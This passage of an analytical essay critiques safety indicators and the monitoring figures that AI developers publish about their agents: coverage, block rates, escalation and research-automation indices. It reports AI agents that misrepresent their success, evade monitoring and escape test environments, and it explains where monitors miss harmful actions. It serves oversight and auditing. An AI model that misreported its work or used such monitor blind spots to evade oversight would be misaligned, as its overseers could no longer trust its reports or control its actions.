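An indicator's definition can exclude the bad case. For example, a developer might report that its agents made no unauthorised use of company files, where "unauthorised" means against the permissions that its software enforces. This would not count an agent that read the payroll because somebody had set its permissions too widely. In the strictest case, a *tautological indicator*, the definition alone guarantees the result. "None of our approved models carries an unacceptable risk" is tautological if the developer calls a risk unacceptable only when it has refused approval. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* studies the counterpart in formal verification, requirements that every system satisfies vacuously, and shows that they are the same requirements that an engineer could replace with a simpler equivalent. The statement about approved models could likewise be shortened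 to "we did not refuse the models we approved".

A rate is uninformative if its denominator includes only the cases that the developer detected. Suppose agents take 1,000 harmful actions in a month, and a monitor detects 100 of them and blocks 99. The developer reports that it blocked 99% of detected harmful actions, although 901 went ahead. If a better monitor detected 900 and blocked 891, the developer would still report 99%.

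Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a related result about measuring how many faults a check misses. Researchers can insert faults on purpose and count how many the check misses, but they have to exclude changes that turn out to be harmless. When the check is a suite of software tests, treating every change the tests don't react to as harmless saves work, but it also excludes every missed fault, so the measured miss rate is zero however poor the tests are.

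Sometimes one instrument both enforces a rule and measures compliance with it. Suppose a program has to approve each action by an agent and logs each approval, and the developer also uses this log to count the actions. If the program breaks down one night and lets actions through, they will be missing from both the number approved and the total, so the log will still show 100% approval. A separate record of the agents' actions could give a lower figure. Bhardwaj and colleagues use the term "self-attestation" for a broader class of faults, in which the thing being checked supplies the value that the check relies on. An audit of their software found three examples, including a record of which check had run that was based only on the check's own report.

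An indicator also cannot come out badly if every system passes the test behind it. A developer could ask its model whether it intends to harm anyone and report that it said no. A safe model would give this answer, but so would an unsafe model trained to give acceptable answers. Making a test harder does not necessarily help, because its value depends on how differently safe and unsafe systems perform on it. Kaur gives the example of an attack that draws harmful answers from safe and unsafe models alike 90% of the time. If the attack fails, that is no evidence that the model is safe. To find out how often an unsafe system would pass, testers can run the test on a model they know to be dangerous. This is a kind of seeded fault, a known bad case that an auditor inserts to see whether the indicator moves. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report the test's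 results on them.

Counts of completed procedures often provide little evidence of safety. A developer might report that its staff carried out 5,000 safety reviews in a year. The count would be the same if half of the reviews had found serious problems and nobody had acted on them. The count could come out badly if staff skipped reviews, so it is evidence of diligence, and diligent developers may well build safer systems. Its likelihood ratio for safety is therefore probably a little above 1.

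A developer can also set the threshold after it knows the result. Suppose a model scores 38% on a test of hacking skill, and the developer then declares any score below 40% acceptable. If the model had scored 55%, the developer might have set the threshold at 60%. The pass adds no information to the score, so a reader can ignore the pass and consider what a score of 38% means.

Kaur recommends that developers fix and register their criteria before deciding whether to deploy a model, but this helps only if they keep to those criteria. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) argues that if researchers may deviate from their research plan, registering it in advance does not make it easier to judge how severe a test was.

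### How this differs from Goodhart's law

Critics of metrics often cite Goodhart's law, which in its popular form holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The law applies to measures that tracked a goal until people came under pressure to improve them. It doesn't cover an indicator that is satisfied by design, because such an indicator never tracked the goal.

For example, a developer might count the security problems that its staff report each month. As long as staff report most of the problems they notice, a low count is fairly good evidence of security. Suppose the developer then pays bonuses for low counts. Staff start to report fewer of the problems they notice, low counts become common whether or not security is good, and the likelihood ratio falls from perhaps 3 towards 1. If the developer instead counted violations of permissions that its software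 makes impossible to violate, the count would always be zero, so the ratio would be 1 from the start even if nobody manipulated the count.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 sets of safety tests and argues that relying on fixed metrics invites the gaming that Goodhart's law describes. This is plausible, but the review classified the tests' designs and did not measure how much gaming occurs.

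A measure can lose its value in this way without anyone cheating. Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their faulty checks, then tested them on 209 deliberately ruined pieces of work. The checks wrongly accepted none, but the researchers had used the same collection of faults to guide the repairs. When they introduced new kinds of fault without changing the checks, the checks wrongly accepted 23.3%. The original collection was informative when it exposed defects in the checks, but much less so once the researchers had fixed the defects it could find.

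The two problems need different remedies. If a measure has suffered from Goodhart's law, it may help to keep some of the test questions secret, replace them regularly or stop paying bonuses for the result. These steps don't fix an empty indicator, which needs a new definition or an independent source of data. An auditor may recognise Goodhart's law from a score that keeps improving while other evidence of safety does not. An empty indicator may have shown 100% since it was introduced, so an auditor can't detect the problem from its history.

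A developer criticized for a poor figure might also create an empty indicator by narrowing the denominator until the figure can no longer fall. If the old and new definitions are both available, comparing them will show the change.

### When a built-in guarantee is a safety gain

Developers can reasonably answer much of this criticism by saying that an indicator cannot come out badly when they have made the bad outcome impossible, which is the purpose of safety engineering. A railway whose trains cannot move with their doors open will report zero journeys with open doors every month, and its passengers are safer than those of a railway where the number varies. Removing the door mechanism to make the statistics more informative would be absurd.

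The reply is right about the railway because the mechanism guarantees the safety property itself, which is that the doors stay closed while the train is moving. But the evidence for this comes from the mechanism's design and engineers' tests of it. If the mechanism cannot fail, the monthly zero adds nothing to that evidence.

Suppose that learning about a safeguard lowers a reader's estimate of the probability that a system is unsafe from 20% to 10%. If the safeguard guarantees a perfect monthly figure, that figure is equally likely whether or not the system is unsafe, so by Bayes' rule the estimate should stay at 10% after one month and after twelve. A reader who became more confident with each report would be counting the same safeguard repeatedly. Someone who has never heard of the safeguard may learn a little from the first perfect figure, since it suggests that something is preventing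 failures, but could learn more from a description of the design.

The figure is more informative if the guarantee could fail. Door sensors wear out, and a driver running late may find a way to override them. A count of journeys with open doors then shows whether the mechanism still works, provided that the railway detects them with something other than the same sensors, such as platform cameras. Guarantees in software can fail too, or may never have existed. When Bhardwaj and colleagues applied their methods to their own paper, they found six cases where they had openly declared a limit but nothing enforced it, including one in an assumption behind one of their mathematical results.

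The reply is weaker when the guarantee covers only a step towards safety. Suppose that a developer's monitor used to see 60% of its agents' actions, and that the developer rebuilds its systems so that the monitor sees all of them. Suppose also that harmful actions are no more likely to be among those the monitor used to miss, and that it blocks every harmful action it recognises. The benefit then depends on the monitor's catch rate:

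| Harmful actions recognised, among those the monitor sees | Blocked before the change | Blocked after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54% | 90% |
| 10% | 6% | 10% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

The developer can report 100% coverage in every row, even though the redesign is a major improvement in the first row and achieves nothing in the last. The coverage figure follows from the design alone. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own guarantee. They prove that their software never marks a task as done without a verdict from a separate check, but they point out that this doesn't establish that the work deserved the verdict.

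An indicator can also be empty when nothing is wrong. Ben-David and Kupferman note that many vacuous passes are highly informative, but that users regard others as meaningless. For example, a requirement about a chip's printer port will pass vacuously if the engineers deliberately left the port out. An auditor who finds an empty safety indicator should discount it and look for better evidence, but should not conclude from it that the system is unsafe.

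A developer with a strong guarantee can describe the mechanism, explain how it tested it, and report figures that can vary, such as how many hours the mechanism was out of action. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also want developers to explain, in a safety argument, what observed behaviour would make the argument invalid. For the railway, a single platform recording of a train moving with its doors open would do so. A developer that counts its agents' actions from the approving program's own log would struggle to name any entry that could contradict its 100% figure.

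## Figures on the monitoring of AI agents

In its September 2026 post, Anthropic proposed three measures of how a company supervises its AI agents: coverage, latency and escalation. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains them as how much agent activity the company monitors, how long review takes, and how often it flags an agent's behaviour. The post also contains Anthropic's own figures for August, which Mint reports in most detail:

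| Figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Agents working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform | about 30,000 |
| Share of their actions that pass through an online monitor before execution | 100% |
| Decisions that the online monitor blocked | about 1 in 47,000, out of more than 1 billion |
| Transcripts that an offline monitor flagged for further automated review | about 100,000 a week |
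| Cases that reached a person | about 50 a week |

The offline monitor reads transcripts of what agents have done, so unlike the online monitor, it cannot block an action and can only raise an alarm afterwards.

The figures are reasonably consistent with each other. A billion decisions in 31 days among 30,000 agents is about one decision per agent every 80 seconds, a believable pace for software that writes and runs code. But Anthropic introduces the figures as a measurement of "how well the actions of AI agents are overseen", which also depends on the monitors' catch rates.

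### Whether 100% coverage is a measurement

Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic screens every action before the agent carries it out. If the platform cannot carry out an action until the monitor has cleared it, no action can skip the monitor, so the design guarantees the 100% figure.

The coverage figure would be a measurement if Anthropic had compared the monitor's log with a separate count, such as one from the records of the computers the agents work on. A result of 99.7% would then mean that the monitor had missed about 3 million of the billion decisions.

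OpenAI's experience suggests that independent checks can find gaps in monitoring coverage. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), they found that the system may have failed to review about 10% of the traffic it should have monitored from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between May and July. A coverage figure based on intended monitoring would have been 100% for those months. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults the testers found.

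Coverage also depends on which agents the company counts. Anthropic's 100% figure applies only to agents on its most-used internal platform. It probably also leaves out models undergoing tests, for which Anthropic has a separate safeguard. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes this safeguard as a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person. The figures for the main platform don't measure that classifier's coverage or catch rate.

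Suppose agents on the main platform take 1,000 million actions a month, all monitored, and agents elsewhere take 250 million, 60% of them monitored. Company-wide coverage is then 1,150 / 1,250 = 92%. Anthropic has not given such a figure in its risk reporting. Diario TI notes that the August risk report places most high-risk internal use on monitored systems but gives no percentages. The report also describes some traffic of which Anthropic reviews only a 0.2% sample. Companies might count such traffic as covered, because any transcript could be selected for review, or as 0.2% covered.

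Even the word "action" needs a definition. If an agent starts a program that then changes 500 files, that could count as one action or 500.

### What a block rate of 1 in 47,000 can mean

Unlike the coverage figure, the block rate could easily have been higher or lower. It depends on three quantities: the share of the agents' actions that are harmful (*p*), the monitor's catch rate (*r*) and its false-alarm rate (*f*). The monitor blocks a fraction *r* of the harmful actions and a fraction *f* of the harmless ones, which make up 1 − *p* of the total. The share of all actions that it blocks is therefore

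b = r·p + f·(1 − p)

Anthropic published *b*, which comes to about 21,300 blocked decisions in every billion. One equation cannot determine three unknowns, so very different monitors could have produced this number:

| Monitor | Harmful actions | Harmful actions blocked | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches everything, no false alarms | 21,300 | 21,300 | 0 | 0 |
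| Misses nine in ten, no false alarms | 213,000 | 21,300 | 191,700 | 0 |
| Catches nothing | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 21,300 |

The 50,000 in the last row is arbitrary. If a monitor catches no harmful actions, its block rate would be practically the same whether there were none or a million. Anthropic's monitor is unlikely to match any of these extremes, but the block rate does not show which one it is closest to.

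Even if every blocked action was harmless, the equation puts the false-alarm rate at only about 1 in 47,000, so the monitor rarely interrupts legitimate work. This also helps safety, because staff who face constant false alarms tend to stop taking alarms seriously. But a monitor can also have a low false-alarm rate because it blocks only the most blatant cases. Developers usually choose how suspicious an action must look before a monitor blocks it, and raising that threshold lowers the block rate without any change in the agents' behaviour.

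The equation also gives an upper limit on the catch rate, if someone can estimate how common harmful actions are. The monitor blocked at most 21,300 harmful actions per billion, so if there were 100,000 per billion, it caught no more than about 21% of them. An outside estimate of misbehaviour exists, but it is hard to apply here. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce. About 2% of the sessions contained severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success, and about 2% severe cases of agents evading monitoring.

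These rates are per session, while Anthropic's is per decision. Suppose that 2% of sessions contain one harmful decision each. If a session has 200 decisions, that makes 100,000 harmful decisions per billion, and the limit of 21% would apply, but if it has 2,000, that makes only 10,000, and the monitor could have caught them all. Zhang's sessions also came from a public dataset and Transluce's own work, so Anthropic's agents may behave better or worse. In addition, an online monitor may not be meant to block an agent that merely exaggerates its success.

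A harmful action is hard to define. Chetan Arora of Monash University says in The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*: "A monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against." If a company has never specified what its agents may do, two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the monitor was right to block an action. Arora adds that coordination between agents may become visible only at the level of the group. The equation counts each action separately as harmful or harmless, so it leaves out harm that arises only when individually harmless actions combine.

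### From 100,000 flagged transcripts to 50

People see only about 1 in 2,000 of the transcripts that the offline monitor flags. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the monitor flags one or two transcripts per 1,000. If this rate and the weekly total of flagged transcripts come from the same set, the monitor processes 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people see roughly one in every one or two million.

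That many transcripts is hard to reconcile with the billion decisions, because there would be only two to five decisions per transcript in a month. A transcript may be a short piece of an agent's work, or the offline monitor may cover many more agents than the online one. Without the definitions, readers cannot confidently combine the two sets of figures.

A small number of human reviews is not necessarily a bad sign, because most flagged transcripts may be harmless and automated review may be good at discarding them. The important figure is how many harmful transcripts it also discards. Anthropic and OpenAI both test their offline monitoring with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that testers write to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these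 transcripts, but not how often the transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person.

A monitor's detection rate can be much higher than the share of attacks that the whole process catches. Suppose the monitor flags 95% of synthetic attacks, automated review passes 40% of those on to people, and people recognise 80% of the attacks they see. The whole process then catches 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.80 ≈ 30% of the attacks, but the company could truthfully publish the monitor's 95%.

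The figure of 50 may also reflect how many cases the reviewers have time for. If Anthropic sends them the 50 most worrying transcripts each week, the number will be the same in a week with two serious cases and a week with 2,000. If it sends every transcript above a fixed level of concern, the number will rise when agents behave worse, and a steady 50 would be mildly reassuring. Readers would know which method applies if Anthropic published its rule for escalating transcripts.

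Latency figures can cover only the cases a company has detected. Mint reports that the online check usually takes seconds, but according to Diario TI, METR found in its October review of the August risk report that human review was running days behind. The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing* reports that a January incident went undetected until August because Anthropic's first review had missed a set of test sessions.

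Suppose a company detects nine cases after ten minutes each and a tenth after seven months. Its average detection time is ten minutes until it finds the tenth case and about three weeks afterwards, though the median is still ten minutes. Synthetic attacks avoid part of this problem because testers know when each attack began and can count those the monitor never detects. GovAI recommends that companies report the delay between an attack and its detection.

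### Figures that would make the set informative

Two more figures would be enough to solve the equation. Suppose that Anthropic's staff examined a random sample of blocked actions and found that 40% were harmful. The monitor would then have stopped about 8,500 harmful actions per billion. If testers also inserted known bad actions and the monitor blocked 85% of them, there would have been about 10,000 harmful actions in total (8,500 / 0.85), of which 1,500 got through. If the monitor had blocked only 30% of the test cases, the published block rate would still be 1 in 47,000, but the total would be about 28,000, and almost 20,000 would have got through.

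The calculation assumes that the monitor does as well on real harmful actions as on inserted ones. GovAI makes the same point about synthetic attacks, which are informative only if they resemble real ones. The result can also go out of date. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models before release, many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. A catch rate from tests on last year's agents may therefore be too high for this year's, so a developer should publish the test date and the model along with the percentage.

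A developer could also publish how many harmful actions its monitor missed but someone found later, through a complaint, an investigation or a second check with a better monitor. This would give a minimum number of misses. Soni reports that, the day before Anthropic's post, OpenAI announced regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, and began with six. A high count may mean that the monitor is poor or that the company looks hard for its mistakes, so readers would need to know how much it searched.

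Random checks of the actions that a monitor allowed could also help, mainly by detecting large failures. If the monitor had missed 191,700 harmful actions in a billion, a random sample of 10,000 allowed actions would have about an 85% chance of containing at least one. If it had missed 1,500, the chance would be about 1.5%. Provided the reviewers could recognise harm, a clean sample would therefore count heavily against the possibility that the monitor misses nine in ten harmful actions. It would reveal little about rarer failures.

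Figures on outages would make the coverage claim easier to interpret if the developer also reported whether the agents stopped work during them. If the agents kept working, coverage was below 100% for those hours; if they stopped, the company maintained full coverage but lost some work. The developer could also estimate how many agents work outside the main platform. GovAI wants companies to report the monitored share separately for each type of deployment, which would make low coverage on one platform visible even when coverage on another is high.

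Developers may be justified in withholding individual test cases, because publishing them could help people evade the monitor, but publishing an overall catch rate does not reveal which cases the monitor misses.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI lists the activities it monitors instead of giving a percentage. In October, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, it was monitoring internal use of Codex, as well as all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) of its most advanced models. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the coverage as all internal deployments that use tools, which let a model act, for instance by browsing the web or running commands.

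This denominator is wider than Anthropic's, which covers a single platform. It is also reasonable, since a model without tools can do little until somebody acts on what it writes. But "all" may be a measured figure or a goal, and the earlier gap in the monitoring of Codex is a reason to ask which. Monitoring a deployment also does not guarantee that a person will respond. Diario TI reports that OpenAI acknowledges limits on its alerts to staff for some of the traffic it monitors.

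OpenAI has also published evidence on detection from a replay of the records of this summer's attack on the AI company Hugging Face. In the replay, its expanded monitoring system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the system because of that incident, so the test is weaker evidence about other kinds of incidents. A live case in September is better evidence of speed. When a model reached the internet during training, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But this is only one case, and detection times can't be reported for incidents that OpenAI didn't detect.

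OpenAI also reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. GovAI considers this weak evidence, because employees may notice only the obvious cases. If they notice 5% of the harmful transcripts, a monitor could flag all of those and still miss the other 95%. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists more demanding tests: simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system.

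Under its June 2026 plan for controlling AI agents, Google DeepMind would judge monitoring by coverage, detection and response time, Diario TI reports. These measures are similar to Anthropic's, but detection is closer to the catch rate than Anthropic's count of how often monitors flag something. DeepMind has disclosed that a prototype reviewed about a million coding-agent tasks, and that most of the events it flagged came from misunderstandings or excessive zeal rather than hostile intent. The million tasks aren't a coverage figure, because they could be nearly all of DeepMind's agent work or a small part of it. Diario TI found no published outside review of DeepMind's system to compare with METR's work on the other two.

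### The case for publishing the figures anyway

One reason for developers to publish such figures before anyone has perfected them is that a regular series can show change. If Anthropic reported next year that it had 90,000 agents running at a time and still sent 50 cases a week to people, readers would learn that human attention per agent had fallen by two-thirds, even without knowing the catch rate. A change in the block rate is harder to interpret. If it doubled, the agents might have behaved worse, the monitor might have improved, or Anthropic might have lowered the threshold for blocking. Outsiders could still ask for an explanation, which they could not do if the figure were secret.

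OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also treats monitoring as a source of evidence about the company's models. It combines observations from training and deployment with fixed tests and adversarial audits, and discusses the shortcomings of each approach. Monitoring can record behaviour that nobody thought to test for, so flags are still useful evidence even though they are a poor measure of safety on their own.

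Block rates from different companies are comparable only if the companies count decisions the same way. Business Today reports that Anthropic wants other developers to publish similar measurements regularly but acknowledges that standard methods don't yet exist. Suppose two companies have identical agents and monitors, but one counts each command as a decision and the other counts each completed task of 50 commands. If no task contains more than one blocked command and the first company reports a block rate of 1 in 47,000, the second will report 1 in 940.

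Publication also gives outside evaluators specific claims to check. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes dividing a developer's case for its monitoring into six claims for evaluators to check. Three of these are that monitors cover all internal deployments, that they would detect a rogue deployment, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. An evaluator could confirm the claim about coverage from system records, but would need something like the inserted test cases to examine the claim about detection.

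Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators follow its oversight figures. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that developers still have considerable control over which risks outsiders investigate and what they may tell the public. An evaluator could therefore publicly confirm the 100% figure while the catch rate stays in a confidential annex.

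## Figures on AI-led research and on computing power for safety

Anthropic's September post also gives figures on how much of the company's research Claude carries out and how much computing power goes to safety. The research figures matter for safety because AI that speeds up the development of better AI could bring dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. Experts disagree about how to interpret them. CSET reports from a workshop it held in 2025 that some see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

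### How Anthropic measures AI's share of its research

For its R&D Automation Index, Anthropic started with internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint. In July it sampled 20% of this activity each week, and a Claude-based agent catalogued 15,000 tasks, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*. Anthropic's models then rated how far AI had automated the work.

The rating scale comes from _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI divided AI research into more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for problems, and rated each from 0 to 5. The last column of the table shows Anthropic's results for August.

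| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's research work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adds nothing | Levels 0 to 2 together: less than 10% |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for instance with looking things up | |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything | |
| 3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of the task under close human direction | At least 64% |
| 4, "leads" | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
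| 5, "autonomous" | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | None |

In February, the share at level 4 was below 1%. If the August figure is based on about as many tasks as Anthropic catalogued in July, and the tasks are independent, the margin of sampling error is about 0.7 percentage points either way. The ratings are a larger source of doubt. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective", and whether a task is rated level 3 or level 4 depends on how closely a person directed the work, which may not be clear from a chat message.

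If the true share at level 4 were 15%, with another 76% at level 3, a rater that mistakenly rated one in seven level 3 tasks as level 4 would report a level 4 share of 26%. A larger sample would not correct this error. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in having AI judge AI's work. To measure the error, people could rate a few hundred of the tasks again without knowing Claude's ratings. The error's direction is hard to guess from Anthropic's interests, because a high share may both impress investors and alarm regulators.

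Claude's share would also look too high if employees had handed their old work to Claude and moved on to new kinds of work that the index left out. Anthropic compared its tasks with a list from January and found no increase in wholly new tasks done by people, according to TecnoAndroid. But the share can also rise when agents take on work that nobody would have bothered to do before. If people do 100 tasks and agents add 35 small ones, the agents lead 35 of 135, or 26%, without having taken over any of the people's work. Weighting each task by the time a person would need for it would reduce this problem.

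Epoch AI points out that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

### Whether the autonomous share can rise above zero

Engadget quotes Anthropic as stating that Claude is "not operating fully autonomously for any measured subset of AI R&D work". This is the most reassuring of the results, but its value depends on what would have counted as full autonomy.

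If an agent finds a bug in some training code, fixes it and tests the fix, and an employee glances at the result and approves it, a rater using Epoch AI's wording could defend level 4, because a person approved the output, or level 5, because there was "little or no human involvement". Anthropic's version is stricter. According to Mint, a system at level 5 would identify a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement, so even the employee's quick approval keeps the task at level 4.

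A company that requires human approval before any change goes into use will therefore always report zero on Anthropic's version of the scale, whether employees have to step in on every second task or have not found a mistake in months. Because the approval rule guarantees the zero, the figure is no evidence about whether the model could do the work alone (its likelihood ratio is 1). Under Epoch AI's wording, the same company could report more than zero, because a rater could put barely supervised work at level 5.

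How far this applies to Anthropic depends on whether its internal rules let agents put some changes into use without approval. If they do, the zero is a real finding about those changes. Otherwise, it confirms that people followed the rule, which is worth knowing because compulsory approval is a sensible safeguard.

Evidence about the model's ability has to come from other sources. Anthropic could publish how often reviewers correct or reject what agents submit. If reviewers had corrected 40 of every 100 submissions in February and 2 in August, Claude would have come close to working alone even though the level 5 share stayed at zero. Anthropic could also let agents complete some tasks without help in an isolated copy of its systems and compare the results with supervised work.

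The zero has some outside support. When METR assessed Anthropic's research this autumn, the company said that AI speeds up the work mainly by assisting people, not through fully autonomous contributions. METR saw signs, however, that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Anthropic's statement is testimony rather than a measurement, but it does not depend on how level 5 is defined.

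The definition will matter more as people extrapolate the figures. thezvi quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's internal data, that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. If approval is still required in 2028, a level 5 share of zero will not show that his forecast was wrong.

### Computing power for safety

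In the week from 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. For the AI-driven part of that research, the share going to safety was about 12%. These figures could easily have been different, but they depend on what Anthropic labels as safety.

A lot of AI research serves both commercial and safety purposes. Training a model to follow instructions more exactly makes it more useful to customers, and may also make it less likely to exceed its permissions. If a company spends 6% of its computing power on purely safety projects and 8% on this kind of training, it can report a safety share of either 6% or 14%, depending on whether it counts the training. Anthropic describes its estimates as conservative, according to Business Today, which suggests that it left out some borderline work. Readers can't tell how much it left out, and a company with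 a broader definition of safety research could report a larger share while doing less.

A single week is also a short sample. Training a large model can occupy much of a company's computing power for a long time, which lowers safety's share until training ends. If safety uses 6 of 100 units during training and the total then falls to 60, its share rises from 6% to 10% with no change in safety work.

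If AI-driven research is part of the research total, it can't account for more than about half of the computing power, because otherwise the 12% of it that goes to safety would alone exceed 6% of the total. If it accounts for a quarter, the safety share of the remaining research is (6 − 0.25 × 12) / 0.75 = 4%. The share may be higher in AI-driven research because Anthropic directs its agents towards safety, or because the largest training runs don't count as AI-driven.

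Anthropic itself warns that computing power is an imperfect measure of a company's focus on safety. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic's reason is that safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing as much computing power as training a leading model. Spending a low share of computing power on safety therefore doesn't prove neglect, and a high share could come from an inefficient method.

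News reports can also change a figure's label. Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring". Monitoring is only one kind of safety work, so readers could easily conclude that Anthropic uses around a tenth of its computing power to monitor its agents, which the company did not claim.

### The share of code that AI writes

Before the index, Anthropic's best-known figure on AI's role in its research was the share of its code that Claude writes. The figure appeared in June in *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay that used internal data to argue that AI was already accelerating AI development. According to The Decoder, Claude wrote over 80% of production code, the code in Anthropic's working systems, and over 90% when scripts and experiments were included. The Decoder's headline used the higher figure.

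Neither percentage measures how much more research Anthropic gets done. Suppose engineers write 1,000 lines of code a week. If Claude takes over 900 of them, its share is 90%, and the engineers have time for other things. If the engineers still write all 1,000 lines and Claude adds 9,000 lines of tests and one-off scripts, its share is also 90%, but nobody has saved any time, and somebody may have to read the extra lines.

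Reading them is apparently a problem. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, and refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole process gains when one part of it becomes faster. If a part used to take up a share *s* of the total time and becomes *k* times as fast, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

If writing code used to take 40% of the time in a research project, a model that wrote it instantly would make the project at most 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as fast. Longer reviews would reduce the gain.

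The same rule shows why the R&D Automation Index does not measure the pace of research. In this example, Anthropic's percentages are assumed to correspond to shares of working time. If the tasks that Claude leads now take no time and everything else takes as long as before, research is 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also halves the time for the 64% of tasks on which it collaborates, the speed-up is 1 / (0.10 + 0.32) ≈ 2.4. The index would be the same in both cases, but only the larger speed-up exceeds the doubling that Anthropic's safety policy treats as a threshold.

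### The acceleration threshold

Testing whether AI-assisted research has doubled the pace of progress requires choosing among possible measures of capabilities, periods to compare with, and ways to separate AI's contribution from that of extra staff, more computing power and good ideas.

Anthropic used to rely partly on asking its employees. Its February risk report cited a survey of how they used its models, along with internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR (2026) considered the survey results little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of problems with the sample size, the questions and their framing, and because earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

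METR also objected that the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate the work. The same objection applies to the zero at level 5, because a company's research could become twice as fast even if an employee approved every step.

By the autumn, Anthropic's system cards included estimates of the acceleration. The September card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a figure of 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times. Both figures are below two, but the Opus figure is only a lower bound.

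### METR's assessment

METR worked at Anthropic for about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published its findings on 5 November. Most of what it received would never appear in a system card. The list that thezvi quotes includes test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for different kinds of training, internal surveys, staff numbers and spending on agents. METR also held about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic considered information too sensitive to hand over. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR does not accept payment for its work, but AI companies have given it free access to their models.

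The main public result uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. METR estimates that this number has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Taking the other evidence into account as well, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also accounts for doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

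The Haiku card gives 1.7 and METR's report gives 1.9 because the two estimates included different models. METR added new models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic finished training these three models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. With public models alone, thezvi writes, one could argue that there had been a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. An outsider without the newest data could therefore have done the calculation correctly and reached a more reassuring answer.

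METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

Employees gave a far higher figure for AI's contribution. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers and partly because a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as a gain in the company's. The polls and the benchmark result could both be right under Amdahl's law. If half of the time needed to improve a model goes on training runs and other waiting that employees can't shorten, making the other half 12 times as fast speeds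 up the whole process by a factor of only 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 12) ≈ 1.85.

This assessment was only partly independent, because Anthropic supplied both the test scores and the index that combines them. METR chose which questions to ask, which comparisons to trust and what to conclude, so its work is a better check on Anthropic's selection and interpretation of data than on the data themselves. The conclusion is somewhat more credible because METR had not expected it. According to thezvi, METR's team had not anticipated substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

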